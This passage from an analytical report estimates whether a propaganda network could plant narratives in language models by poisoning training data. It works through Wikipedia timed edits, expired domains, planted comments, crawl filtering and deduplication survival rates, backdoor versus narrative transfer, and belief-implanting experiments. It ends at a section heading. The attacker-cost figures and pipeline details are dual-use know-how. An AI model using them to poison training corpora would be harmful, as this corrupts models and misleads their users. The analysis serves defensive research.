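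The 4.3 percent appears to be a mistake. OLMo's training data came from the Dolma corpus. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14 percent. With that figure, the attacker's share would be about 0.009 percent, less than a tenth of what Zhang's team needed. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight, but training on it twice would only double the attacker's share.

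In the newer Dolma 3, the share is smaller still. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 percent of documents, and argue that research on poisoning has paid too much attention to such a small source. This figure cannot replace the 4.3 percent in the earlier calculation, because it counts documents and the other counts tokens. It also describes the pool of text from which the developers selected their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models trained with Dolma 3, has both counts for the pool and for the final mix:

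| Corpus | Wikipedia's share of tokens | 6.5% of that share | Wikipedia's share of documents | 6.5% of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.14% | 0.009% | 0.14% | 403,000 |
| Dolma 3, full pool | 0.04% | 0.003% | 0.067% | 434,000 |
| Dolma 3, training mix | 0.04% | 0.003% | 0.11% | 276,000 |

In the Dolma 3 training mix, an attacker who replaced every word of Wikipedia would control less than half of the 0.1 percent. The token shares in the table are also high estimates, because they assume that each successful edit replaces a whole article. The average Wikipedia document in the mix has about 590 tokens, so if each edit added only one 30-token sentence, the poison share would be about a twentieth of the amount shown.

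Wikipedia's shrinking share of the training corpus offers little protection against a simple backdoor, because 276,000 documents is about 1,100 times the number used in the laboratory. The shrinking share matters more to a campaign about a well-known subject, because 0.003 percent of the corpus is small compared with everything else written about that subject.

Timing is another problem for a news campaign. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 comes from dumps made in March 2023, although the Olmo 3 report appeared in December 2025. Edits made after March 2023, including any about later events, could not have entered the corpus through this source. Developers can keep using an old copy for a long time. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents a suite of open language models, uses the Dolma 3 mix with a Wikipedia portion carried over from an earlier version of Dolma.

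The same habit would help anyone whose edit did get into the right dump. A sentence that volunteers removed within an hour in March 2023 could still be in the training data of a model built in late 2026. Whether a particular model trained on it would depend partly on luck, because a run of 2 trillion tokens uses only about 30 percent of the Wikipedia portion, according to *SwaFlow*.

Soldaini and colleagues describe cleaning Wikipedia only lightly, by removing the markup and dropping pages of 25 words or fewer. Web pages had to pass a much longer series of filters. An altered article that reached the Wikipedia dump therefore had a better chance of reaching the model than an ordinary web page did.

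### Hashes and delays

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten image datasets about the problem and suggested that they publish a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the dataset can compute each image's hash and discard the images whose hashes do not match the published ones.

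By the time the paper was revised, six of the ten datasets (four from LAION and the two Conceptual Captions datasets) had hashes for their images. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

The check rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A user who turned on the check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless, which is a strong reason to leave it off. Two older datasets of celebrity faces had hashes before the team raised the problem, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

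One of the two changes the team proposed to the Wikipedia dumps was to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker could not predict when a particular article would be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying took 24 hours, a malicious edit made at a random time would be online for about a tenth of that period, and the team estimated that 89.5 percent of articles would be safe from such edits. The estimate assumes that the attacker does not restore the edit from another account.

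The other proposal was to hold back each copy and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. A delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. The revised version does not report whether Wikimedia adopted either proposal.

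Both proposals rely on editors recognising malicious edits. Editors usually recognise crude vandalism, but a slanted, plausible sentence with a source attached may stay in an article for months, long enough to be in the next dump without any special timing. This kind of edit is also more useful for spreading a narrative, because human readers will see it too.

The team had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, where no editor reviews the pages and there is no trusted original to compare them with. They suggested that developers could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would be hard for an isolated attacker to arrange. But if developers applied this rule to news stories, it would do little against the Pravda network, whose many sites carry the same material.

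### A network that owns its websites

Split-view poisoning works because the maintainer of a dataset and its users fetch the same address at different times. Developers mostly build text corpora from stored copies instead, such as those in Common Crawl, which keeps the text of each page as well as its address. Dolma 3 uses 104 crawls ending in December 2024, so someone who bought a domain after that date could not change what the corpus contains.

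The buyer of an expired domain could still get new text into the next crawl. Carlini and colleagues discuss this attack but did not test it. They note that no moderator would remove the text, so the buyer would only have to keep the domain. But this amounts to running a website and waiting for a crawler to visit. An old domain may have the advantage that the crawler already knows its addresses, but a propaganda network can register new domains and get those crawled too.

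Crawlers evidently do visit the Pravda network, since DFRLab found some 40,000 of its English-language pages in Common Crawl, so the network doesn't need to buy expired domains or time its edits. Its pages would also pass the hash check, because they have contained what their owner intended from the beginning. The work on expired domains and timed edits should therefore raise estimates of the probability that some outsider could poison some dataset, but it should hardly change the estimate for this campaign.

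One calculation in the paper does bear on such networks, because it shows how much the share of planted text depends on the corpus. A megabyte of planted text would be 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. If the same megabyte got through the selection for CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, it would be 0.0012 percent of the English part but 9.1 percent of the part for Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. Pravda pages could therefore make up a much larger share of the training text in a small language than in English. This applies only to multilingual models, since the Dolma 3 developers discarded web pages that were not in English.

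Based on DFRLab's count, at least 250 English-language Pravda pages almost certainly reach Common Crawl. The probability that those pages then enter a training set is lower, because developers discard most of what the crawler collects before they train on it.

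## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

The Dolma 3 pipeline kept 9.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, or 3.8 percent. *Olmo 3* gives a count for each main step, which shows where a planted page is most likely to be removed.

| Step | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
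| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |

### From web page to training document

Common Crawl's crawler fetches a page and stores its HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. It does not run the page's scripts, so it misses anything they would load. An extraction program then keeps what looks like the main text.

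The Dolma 3 developers next applied rule-based filters. They dropped sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then pages that were too short, too long or highly repetitive, had too many symbols or too few letters, or contained stock spam phrases. They ran a small language classifier on the remaining pages and kept only those classified as English.

Deduplication removed three-quarters of what was left. When several domains carried the same article with different headers or footers, the developers kept only the most recently crawled copy.

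Finally, a quality classifier scored each page by its resemblance to examples of good text. For Dolma 3, the good examples were mostly chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations, while the poor examples were ordinary web pages. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them by score within each topic. One example in the report removes the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times. A planted page that scored well could therefore count several times towards the dose.

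None of these steps checks whether a page is true.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues developed an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate how likely planted text is to be included in training data, and applied it to public comments. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In their own copies of the pages with comments, they replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The program that extracts text from the pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.

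The team then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters. The rule-based filters passed 28.8 percent, the language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1 percent of what remained. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5 percent. Adding a deduplication step made no difference. The whole calculation is

inclusion probability = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, but the measured factors support the lower figure.

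An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must try about n/p pages, where p is the probability that a page is included. At the measured probability of 0.13 percent, 250 documents would take about 190,000 pages. The paper's range of 100,000 to 1 million pages corresponds to probabilities from 0.25 down to 0.025 percent, so the lower end of the range assumes a higher probability than the team measured.

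Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comments. A comment that appears on a page has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the corpus (0.719 × 0.055), so about 6,300 such comments would be enough.

However, not every page with comments accepts them from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429, or 23 percent, had a form that did not require an account. If only those pages are open to an attacker, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03 percent and the number of pages to try rises to more than 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would raise that number further. For ethical reasons, the team posted comments only on its own test installations of WordPress, so it did not measure how many would get past a real site's defences. The upper end of the paper's range is probably more realistic.

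Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But to poison that much, someone would have to comment on every page that has comments. If 3.4 percent is typical, the crawls behind Dolma 3 contain about 8.6 billion copies of such pages. Like the 6.5 percent figure for Wikipedia, the estimate is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

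The wording of a comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. When the team had GPT-4.1 reword the planted comments over several rounds, using earlier results, survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate whole documents, and a short comment changes a page very little.

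The estimate therefore does not apply directly to a propaganda network, which writes the whole page. Such a network does not need to find a comment section, and nearly all its English pages should pass the language filter, which removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it in the simulation. But its pages have to pass the quality filter on their own, whereas a comment benefits from the quality of the page around it.

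### Advertisements do not get through

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They examined programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on a page as it loads and which might seem an easier way to put text on thousands of established sites. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders because the script that fills them had never run.

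Some AI crawlers do run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but 76 percent of all slots held the ad in a separate frame, which keeps its words out of the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent did put text on the page, but the team found only topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

The probability of capture is therefore close to zero, however many advertisements a campaign buys. The team left out sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and publishes like its own. These would reach a crawler as ordinary text, so they would face much the same filters as any other article.

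### Rewriting removes triggers but keeps claims

Graf and colleagues tested what happens to poisoned text when developers have a model rewrite web text. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

The table shows how often each kind survived. The last column is the 190,000 pages calculated above divided by each kind's survival rate, assuming all four kinds pass the earlier filters equally often.

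| Planted text | Survived rewriting | Pages to try for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% | 16 million |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% | 19 million |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% | 2.8 million |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 290,000 |

In the third row, the harmful answer survived in 70 percent of documents, but its trigger usually did not. A paraphrasing model tends to keep the meaning of a passage and drop a meaningless string. A backdoor depends on that string, but a narrative can make the same claim in completely different words. The team therefore chose belief claims for its own training experiment.

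At least at this stage, a narrative was easier to plant than a backdoor, contrary to the usual assumption. But the result comes from one model and one prompt, and the claims were mild, such as that Citroën makes more comfortable cars than Renault. A model asked to paraphrase a false report of a massacre might soften it, add a caveat or refuse, and the team did not test claims like that.

### The same text in other pipelines

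HALFLIFE used a single pipeline, but how much planted text survives depends heavily on the pipeline. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed bad data to crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, produces fluent text with deliberate errors. In a sample of 158 text documents, about 70 percent had fabricated facts, broken logic or other defects.

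The team rebuilt the filtering pipelines of three open English corpora drawn from Common Crawl and ran the text through each one. FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens, C4 is older and uses simpler filtering rules, and DCLM-baseline is filtered much more strictly.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
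| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The fabricated text survived filtering more often than ordinary web pages in two of the three pipelines, largely because only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English. Its survival rate under C4 was about 500 times its rate under DCLM-baseline. An estimate of how much planted text survives one pipeline could therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds for another.

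The Poison Fountain text that the filters removed mostly failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. Much of the text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removed real documentation even more often. The DCLM-baseline quality classifier, applied directly, approved 43 percent of the fabricated text but only 11 percent of real English pages. Documents containing poison from three published attacks passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the same documents without the poison.

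The study also provides a small check on simulations of this kind. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls captured 36 pages from one such maze. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3 percent of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 should have ended up in the published FineWeb dataset. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one maze page. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rebuilt pipeline can predict what ends up in a real corpus.

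There is no equivalent check for commercial models because, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note, AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they store. Those crawlers may visit different sites from Common Crawl, and the companies' filters may be stricter than any of these or different in other ways.

### Russian state media in FineWeb

At least one training corpus already contains much of the material that a pro-Kremlin campaign would want in it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million pages from state media websites in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. That count includes pages from public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as from outlets under government control.

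Russia accounts for 8.26 million of the English pages, second only to the United States. All of Russia's pages come from outlets the team classed as state-controlled, such as RT and TASS. These pages had already passed FineWeb's filters, so the count doesn't depend on a simulation. It is about 33,000 times the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiment, but only about 0.03 percent of FineWeb's roughly 25 billion English pages.

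State media from all countries made up 0.36 percent of English pages in the 2013 crawls and 0.19 percent in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6 percent in early 2017. Over the same period, the state-controlled share of those pages rose from 39 to 93 percent, mainly because independent public media declined. Multiplying the figures shows that independent public media fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent of all English pages, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent.

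The share of pages from controlled outlets rose for two main reasons. In 2016, the number of pages from these outlets more than doubled. From 2024, independent publishers increasingly blocked web crawlers, and the number of their pages fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. The withdrawal of reliable publishers may help a campaign as much as getting more of its own pages into the corpus, because it removes competing text.

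The figures depend on how Li and colleagues classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels put the US broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Europe in the controlled group for the first time. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises steeply, from 33 to 82 percent. The researchers also measured state media as a share of all web pages, including shops and recipes. State media's share of news pages alone would be much higher, and would better indicate how much text competes with a news story.

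In smaller languages, the shares are far larger:

| Language | State media's share of pages | Total pages in FineWeb-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 166,000 |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 238,000 |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 2.1 million |
| Russian | 1.0% | 699 million |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 636 million |

The state media share of the Uyghur text is only about 30,000 pages. Russian has about 7 million pages of state media, but they make up just 1 percent of the Russian text.

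These pages also make it harder to blame a particular network when a model has learned a Kremlin narrative in training, because the model could have learned it directly from RT.

### Many copies of one article

Posting the same story on many sites adds less text to a training corpus than the number of pages suggests. The Dolma 3 rules reduce a hundred near-identical copies of an English article to one document. Translations don't count as near-identical copies, so they can all survive in a multilingual corpus.

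*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a stricter process. The dataset's developers first reduced near-identical documents to one copy, then deleted every copy of long passages that still appeared in several documents. A widely syndicated paragraph could disappear from that corpus.

FineWeb keeps more duplicates because its developers removed them only within each crawl. An article that stays online for years can enter the corpus again with every new crawl. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest version of each web address, their English collection shrank from 79 million pages to 21 million. The 8.26 million Russian pages therefore include many repeats.

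Comparing new documents with all earlier releases would remove many of these. *PUFFER* (2026) presents a tool for doing this and tests it on data from Dolma 3. The tool removed about 2 percent of documents in the first release and about 40 percent near the hundredth.

### From one page to a whole campaign

A campaign can be almost certain to get 250 pages into the corpus even if each page has a very small chance of being included. If a campaign has N pages in a crawl and each survives with probability s, the expected number in the corpus is N × s. For the 40,000 English pages that DFRLab found for the Pravda network, a survival rate of just over 0.6 percent would give an expected 250 pages.

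Figures for unfiltered web pages give a rough idea of s, the share of pages that survive. If every page that passed was in English, about 31 percent of the English pages survived the FineWeb pipeline, 54 percent survived C4 and 0.7 percent survived DCLM-baseline. At these rates, about 12,000, 22,000 and 280 of 40,000 pages would survive. The last estimate is barely above 250 and is based on only about four surviving pages, so the true number could easily be lower. None of the estimates accounts for deduplication across a full crawl, which would remove an especially large share of the pages from a network of sites that share articles.

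With this many pages, random losses hardly matter. The inclusion step would fail because of something that affects most of the pages at once, such as a very strict filter, aggressive deduplication or a blocklist. For a developer who uses a pipeline like FineWeb's and takes no special precautions, the chance that at least 250 pages get through is probably above 0.9. For a commercial chatbot, about 0.7 seems more reasonable, because its developer may filter more strictly and, if it knows about the Pravda network, can block the network's roughly 150 domains.

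## How spreading a narrative differs from planting a backdoor

250 Pravda pages in a training corpus would match the laboratory dose in number, but they would contain news stories instead of a trigger and gibberish. The third factor in the product, P(transfer | dose, inclusion), depends on how much that difference in content matters.

### Two definitions

Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker wants a backdoored model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. For a trigger t and almost any prompt x, a backdoor therefore has two requirements:

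P(behaviour | x with t) is high

P(behaviour | x without t) is the same as in a clean model

A narrative campaign has only one requirement. Take the questions that ordinary people ask about a subject, and find the probability that the model's answer to each one supports the campaign's claim. Then

effect = average of [P(support) in the poisoned model − P(support) in a clean model]

and the campaign succeeds to the extent that the effect is above zero.

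| | Backdoor | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | A rare string in the prompt | An ordinary question about the subject |
| Competing text | Almost none | Whatever else the corpus contains on the subject |
| How widely the change must generalise | To any prompt that contains the string | To questions in many wordings, and sometimes in other languages |
| How researchers measure success | They compare one model's outputs with and without the trigger | They compare a poisoned model with a clean one |
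| Whether it must stay hidden | Yes, until someone uses the trigger | No, because it works only if users see it |

Researchers can measure a backdoor's effect by comparing the same model's responses with and without the trigger. To measure a narrative's effect, they need a second model that had the same training except for the campaign's text. Researchers who train their own models can make one, but an outsider auditing a commercial chatbot has no such model for comparison.

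Getting a model to generalise is also harder with a narrative than with a backdoor. In the gibberish experiment, the test prompts closely resembled the poisoned documents, with ordinary text followed by the trigger. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter chatbot model on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then gave it related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The claim affected these tasks much more when they trained the model on 40,000 varied documents than when they used 40,000 paraphrases of a single text. The variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly. A network that republishes the same articles on many sites may therefore get a model to repeat a claim without much affecting its answers to related questions.

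Anyone can discover a narrative by asking the model about the subject, but its origin is much harder to trace because a single slanted answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Competing text

The main argument against applying the 250-document figure to narratives is that a claim about a well-covered subject, unlike a secret trigger, has to compete with documents that contradict it. The ratio k / (k + m), which described the documents containing a trigger, can describe a subject too. If a fraction q of the N clean documents deals with the subject, then m is qN, and k planted documents make up

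share of the text on the subject = k / (k + qN)

For a trigger, q is practically zero, but for a narrative, the competing text grows with the corpus. If one in every 100,000 of FineWeb's roughly 25 billion English pages deals with a certain subject, that makes 250,000 pages, and 250 planted pages would be 0.1 percent of the text on it. A campaign would need to plant 250,000 pages to match the competing text, and twice as many in a corpus twice the size.

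It is unclear which documents to count as competing text. Millions of pages discuss the war in Ukraine, but most of them never mention a particular village or official. If a campaign claims that an official secretly bought a yacht, only pages about that official's finances contradict it directly. Counting every page on the war would greatly overstate the competition, but counting only direct rebuttals would probably understate it, because a model can also learn from related text that a claim is unlikely.

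### Advantages of a narrative

Narratives have some advantages that the backdoor experiments did not test. They consist of ordinary prose, with little that a filter would flag, and Graf and colleagues found that claims survive rewriting far more often than triggers do. A campaign can also publish on a large scale. At its 2024 rate, the Pravda network would publish 250,000 articles in about 25 days, although filtering and deduplication would remove many of them.

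Even a backdoor that works every time changes no answers until someone enters its trigger, whereas a narrative can affect answers to ordinary questions. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about a war every week. If a campaign raises the share of answers that repeat its narrative by one percentage point, it changes 10,000 answers a week.

A propagandist might be satisfied with a shift of one percentage point, which would be too small to count as a success in any backdoor experiment. Such a shift would also be very hard to detect. By the usual standards of statistical testing, an auditor would need nearly 15,000 answers from each of two models to tell a rate of 11 percent from one of 10 percent.

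Of these advantages, ordinary prose and large volume mainly make inclusion more likely, not transfer. The lower bar for success makes transfer more likely, but it also changes the claim, because most readers would not say a campaign had "compromised" a chatbot if it shifted one answer in a hundred.

### When documents contradict each other

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours a true account over a false one when the corpus contains both. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total it assigned to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in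 its training text would score 50 percent.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters rated the correct solution as more probable in 59 percent of cases, a modest preference for the truth. That preference disappeared when all the errors in each type of problem came from a single false rule. Models of four sizes then scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, falling below 50 mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The more common account had a clear advantage. When the false rule appeared in 60 percent of the examples, the model rated the false solution as more probable in 72 percent of cases. That share rose to 90 percent when the false rule appeared in 80 percent of the examples.

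Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with Wikipedia paragraphs in which one country consistently replaced another, such as "Japan" for every "France". A story that many websites tell in the same way is more like these consistent errors than random ones. If the result carries over, a true account's main protection in training is the amount of text that supports it. A campaign would then be more likely to succeed on an obscure subject, where it can produce most of the text, than on a well-covered one.

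Krestnikov's result may not apply to real campaigns, because the largest models tested had about 3 billion parameters and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. The models did favour correct solutions over one other kind of consistent error, and Krestnikov could not explain why. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, after control experiments failed to support it.

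In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested models that had already learned the correct answers. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a narrow corpus about 52 settled facts, such as the capital of France. Each statement appeared in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They varied the share of statements that gave a plausible wrong answer.

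| False share of the new corpus | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Between a quarter and a third of answers typically matched neither version. If these made up 30 percent, the false version accounted for roughly 10 percent of the remaining answers at a share of 0.1 and a little over 40 percent at 0.5. The models therefore came quite close to repeating each version as often as they had seen it. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that a false share of 50 percent was enough to flip over 55 percent of answers, but its own results put the figure at about 30 percent.)

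These results fit the argument about shares but do not prove it, because the models might have responded to the number of false documents instead. Every run lasted 12,000 steps, so a larger false share also meant more false documents. The full dataset has about 700 examples per fact, which would mean about 70 false ones at a share of 0.1 and 350 at 0.5. A better test would keep the number of false documents fixed and add increasing numbers of true ones.

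Models often kept their answers through a long stretch of training and then switched many of them to the false version within a short time. When all the new text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper gives this as about 100,000 tokens, although its batch settings would allow up to a million. The measure may account for part of the abruptness, because it records only which of two answers is more probable and so turns a gradual change into a switch. But if the pattern is real, researchers cannot assume that a tenth of the false text has a tenth of the effect.

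More surprisingly, the false text shifted the models more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones. The common facts must have appeared many times in the models' original training text, but that did not protect the models from concentrated false text later. If a developer keeps updating a model with recent web pages, the campaign's share of the new text may matter more than its share of all the model's training text.

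Such updates would have to be extremely one-sided to match this experiment, in which the whole new corpus concerned 52 facts. The training also damaged the models. Their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, and late in training some of their explanations became repetitive loops. A developer would probably notice this before releasing the model.

Style can also affect which account a model learns. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that when documents conflict, models learn faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and that larger models show this more clearly. The team attributes the preference to such text having features that agree with most of the data. Counting the documents on each side may therefore underrate a polished news article and overrate a careless post. A source's apparent authority may matter less. When Slocum's team replaced the people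 and institutions in its documents with famous ones, or removed them, the model learned the false claims about equally well.

### A threshold for learning anything

Text that doesn't contradict the campaign can also compete with it, because a model can store only a limited number of facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. The web text did not contradict the biographies.

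A model with 70 million parameters, trained on text that included biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. With a 410-million-parameter model and biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30 percent share, then reached 80 percent at a 40 percent share.

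Much longer training barely helped below the threshold. With the share at 20 percent, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Many repetitions were not enough to teach the model these facts, unlike with the gibberish backdoor.

The team explains this as a problem of limited space. A model lowers its prediction error most by storing whatever gives the greatest improvement for the space it takes up. If a fact appears too rarely, the model does better to use the space for general patterns in web text. The theory predicts a minimum frequency for each fact:

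minimum frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here M is the model's size, and α describes how quickly error on web text falls as the model grows. The exponent was about 1.15 in the experiments, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about fourteen times rarer. The team found a similar pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views to roughly estimate how often a fact appears on the web.

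A threshold of 30 percent is less daunting for a campaign than it sounds, because it covers 320,000 people, each with a share of about one token in a million. A campaign that repeats a few stories thousands of times is in a better position than these biographies, where a huge number of facts had to fit in the same space. When the team kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the larger model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37 percent.

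Under the formula, a frequency threshold could also look much like the near-constant count found for backdoors, as long as models and corpora grow together. In the main backdoor experiment, the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, M. The minimum number of documents is the minimum frequency, which scales as M^(−1.15), times the size of the corpus, so it would scale as M^(−0.15). It would fall by a little over a third across the 22-fold range of model sizes.

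However, if a developer trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text, the minimum number of documents rises tenfold. The backdoor runs with half and double the usual data showed no sign of a threshold based purely on frequency, so this calculation probably does not explain the backdoor result. But it is a reason not to assume that the number of documents needed would also stay constant for facts.

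Models do not learn every real fact at a sharp frequency threshold. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what a model with about a billion parameters had learned after every 20,000 training steps. The model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot others that appeared more than a thousand times. Gu's team also expects less abrupt changes in mixed, real-world text, because some facts are easier to learn than others. So a frequency threshold is best read as a rough guide to the average fact.

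### Cases near the boundary

A narrative most resembles a backdoor when it describes an invented event that nobody else covers. If a campaign makes up a battle in a village that hardly anyone has written about, the village's name works much like a trigger, and the campaign's articles may be almost the only text about it. Slocum's team planted some false claims about events after the model's training had ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The model had no earlier text to contradict them. The team also trained classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and the classifiers failed on all of these recent events.

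That result somewhat overstates how easy it is to plant such claims. The real events were surprising, so the model treated many of the false versions as plausible before any training. Few people will ask about an invented event unless the story spreads. If it does, journalists and fact-checkers will write about it, and their articles will compete with it in the next model's training data. The story may have more influence through retrieval, when a search finds little else.

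There is plenty of text about brands, but no settled answer about which of two is better. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of companies, planted 40 in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They compared the probability of an answer that favoured one company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. Their clean base models favoured each company about half the time, so even a small push could change which one they favoured. Many political messages also try to shift a preference, for example by presenting one side in a conflict as the more reasonable. But the test measures probabilities, which can shift without changing the answer a user sees.

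A false claim that contradicts a settled fact differs most from a backdoor. Slocum's team taught the model that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the false law in physics problems, but it could still identify the error when asked to find it in a text that stated the false law. Across 24 false claims, the probability that the model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of how well the training would work. The model trained on the gravity claim had seen tens of thousands of documents about it, and a few hundred web pages would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

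Slanted emphasis is harder to classify. Suppose every sentence in a campaign's articles is true, but the articles report only one army's crimes. Other documents do not contradict these articles and can only dilute them by reporting the crimes they leave out. The model could learn which facts to mention without learning anything false, so a test that counts false answers would miss the effect. Fact-checking the corpus would not remove the articles either.

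Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (*Spinning Language Models*, 2021) showed that a model can combine this kind of slant with a trigger. They trained a news-summarising model to write positive summaries whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. Earlier backdoors made a model give wrong outputs, but a slanted summary can still be accurate, because an article can be summarised acceptably in many ways. The attacker does not have to control the prompt, since other people's articles already contain the name.

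In the main test, a separate classifier rated 41 percent of an ordinary model's summaries as positive. The altered model's figure was about 40 percent without the trigger and 65 percent with it. The summaries produced with the trigger were nearly as close to human-written ones as the ordinary model's were. The size of the increase depended on the name used as the trigger, but had no obvious relation to how common that name was. "Twitter" raised the figure by 28 points, "United Nations" by 10 and the invented name "Mark De Man" by 27.

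Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov controlled the training procedure and directly rewarded positive wording, which a propagandist who only publishes a website can't do. Their result therefore doesn't show that competing text gives a famous name no protection. When they altered only the training data, the increase was 12.5 points. To get it, they added almost 80,000 slanted summaries to about 204,000 normal ones, so 28 percent of the combined dataset was poisoned.

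The paper distinguishes its method from fine-tuning a model on biased writing, which needs a large amount of text that already expresses the desired view. For the name of a new politician or product, that text may not exist. The Pravda network already has such text for the subjects it covers, so it can rely on volume there. A topic or name can therefore act as a trigger in a narrative campaign, but a campaign that works only through data still has to outweigh what everyone else writes about that topic or name.

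The probability of transfer therefore differs from claim to claim. It is probably below 0.05 for 250 documents that contradict a settled fact. It could be several times higher for an invented event, because the same 250 documents might be nearly all the text about it.

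## Doses that shift beliefs without a trigger

The best evidence on transfer comes from experiments in which researchers planted claims or preferences in measured amounts and tested the resulting models. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, to plant a backdoor. There is no comparable single figure for changing a model's beliefs, partly because researchers have measured three different outcomes and called them all beliefs.

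### Likelihood, answer and belief

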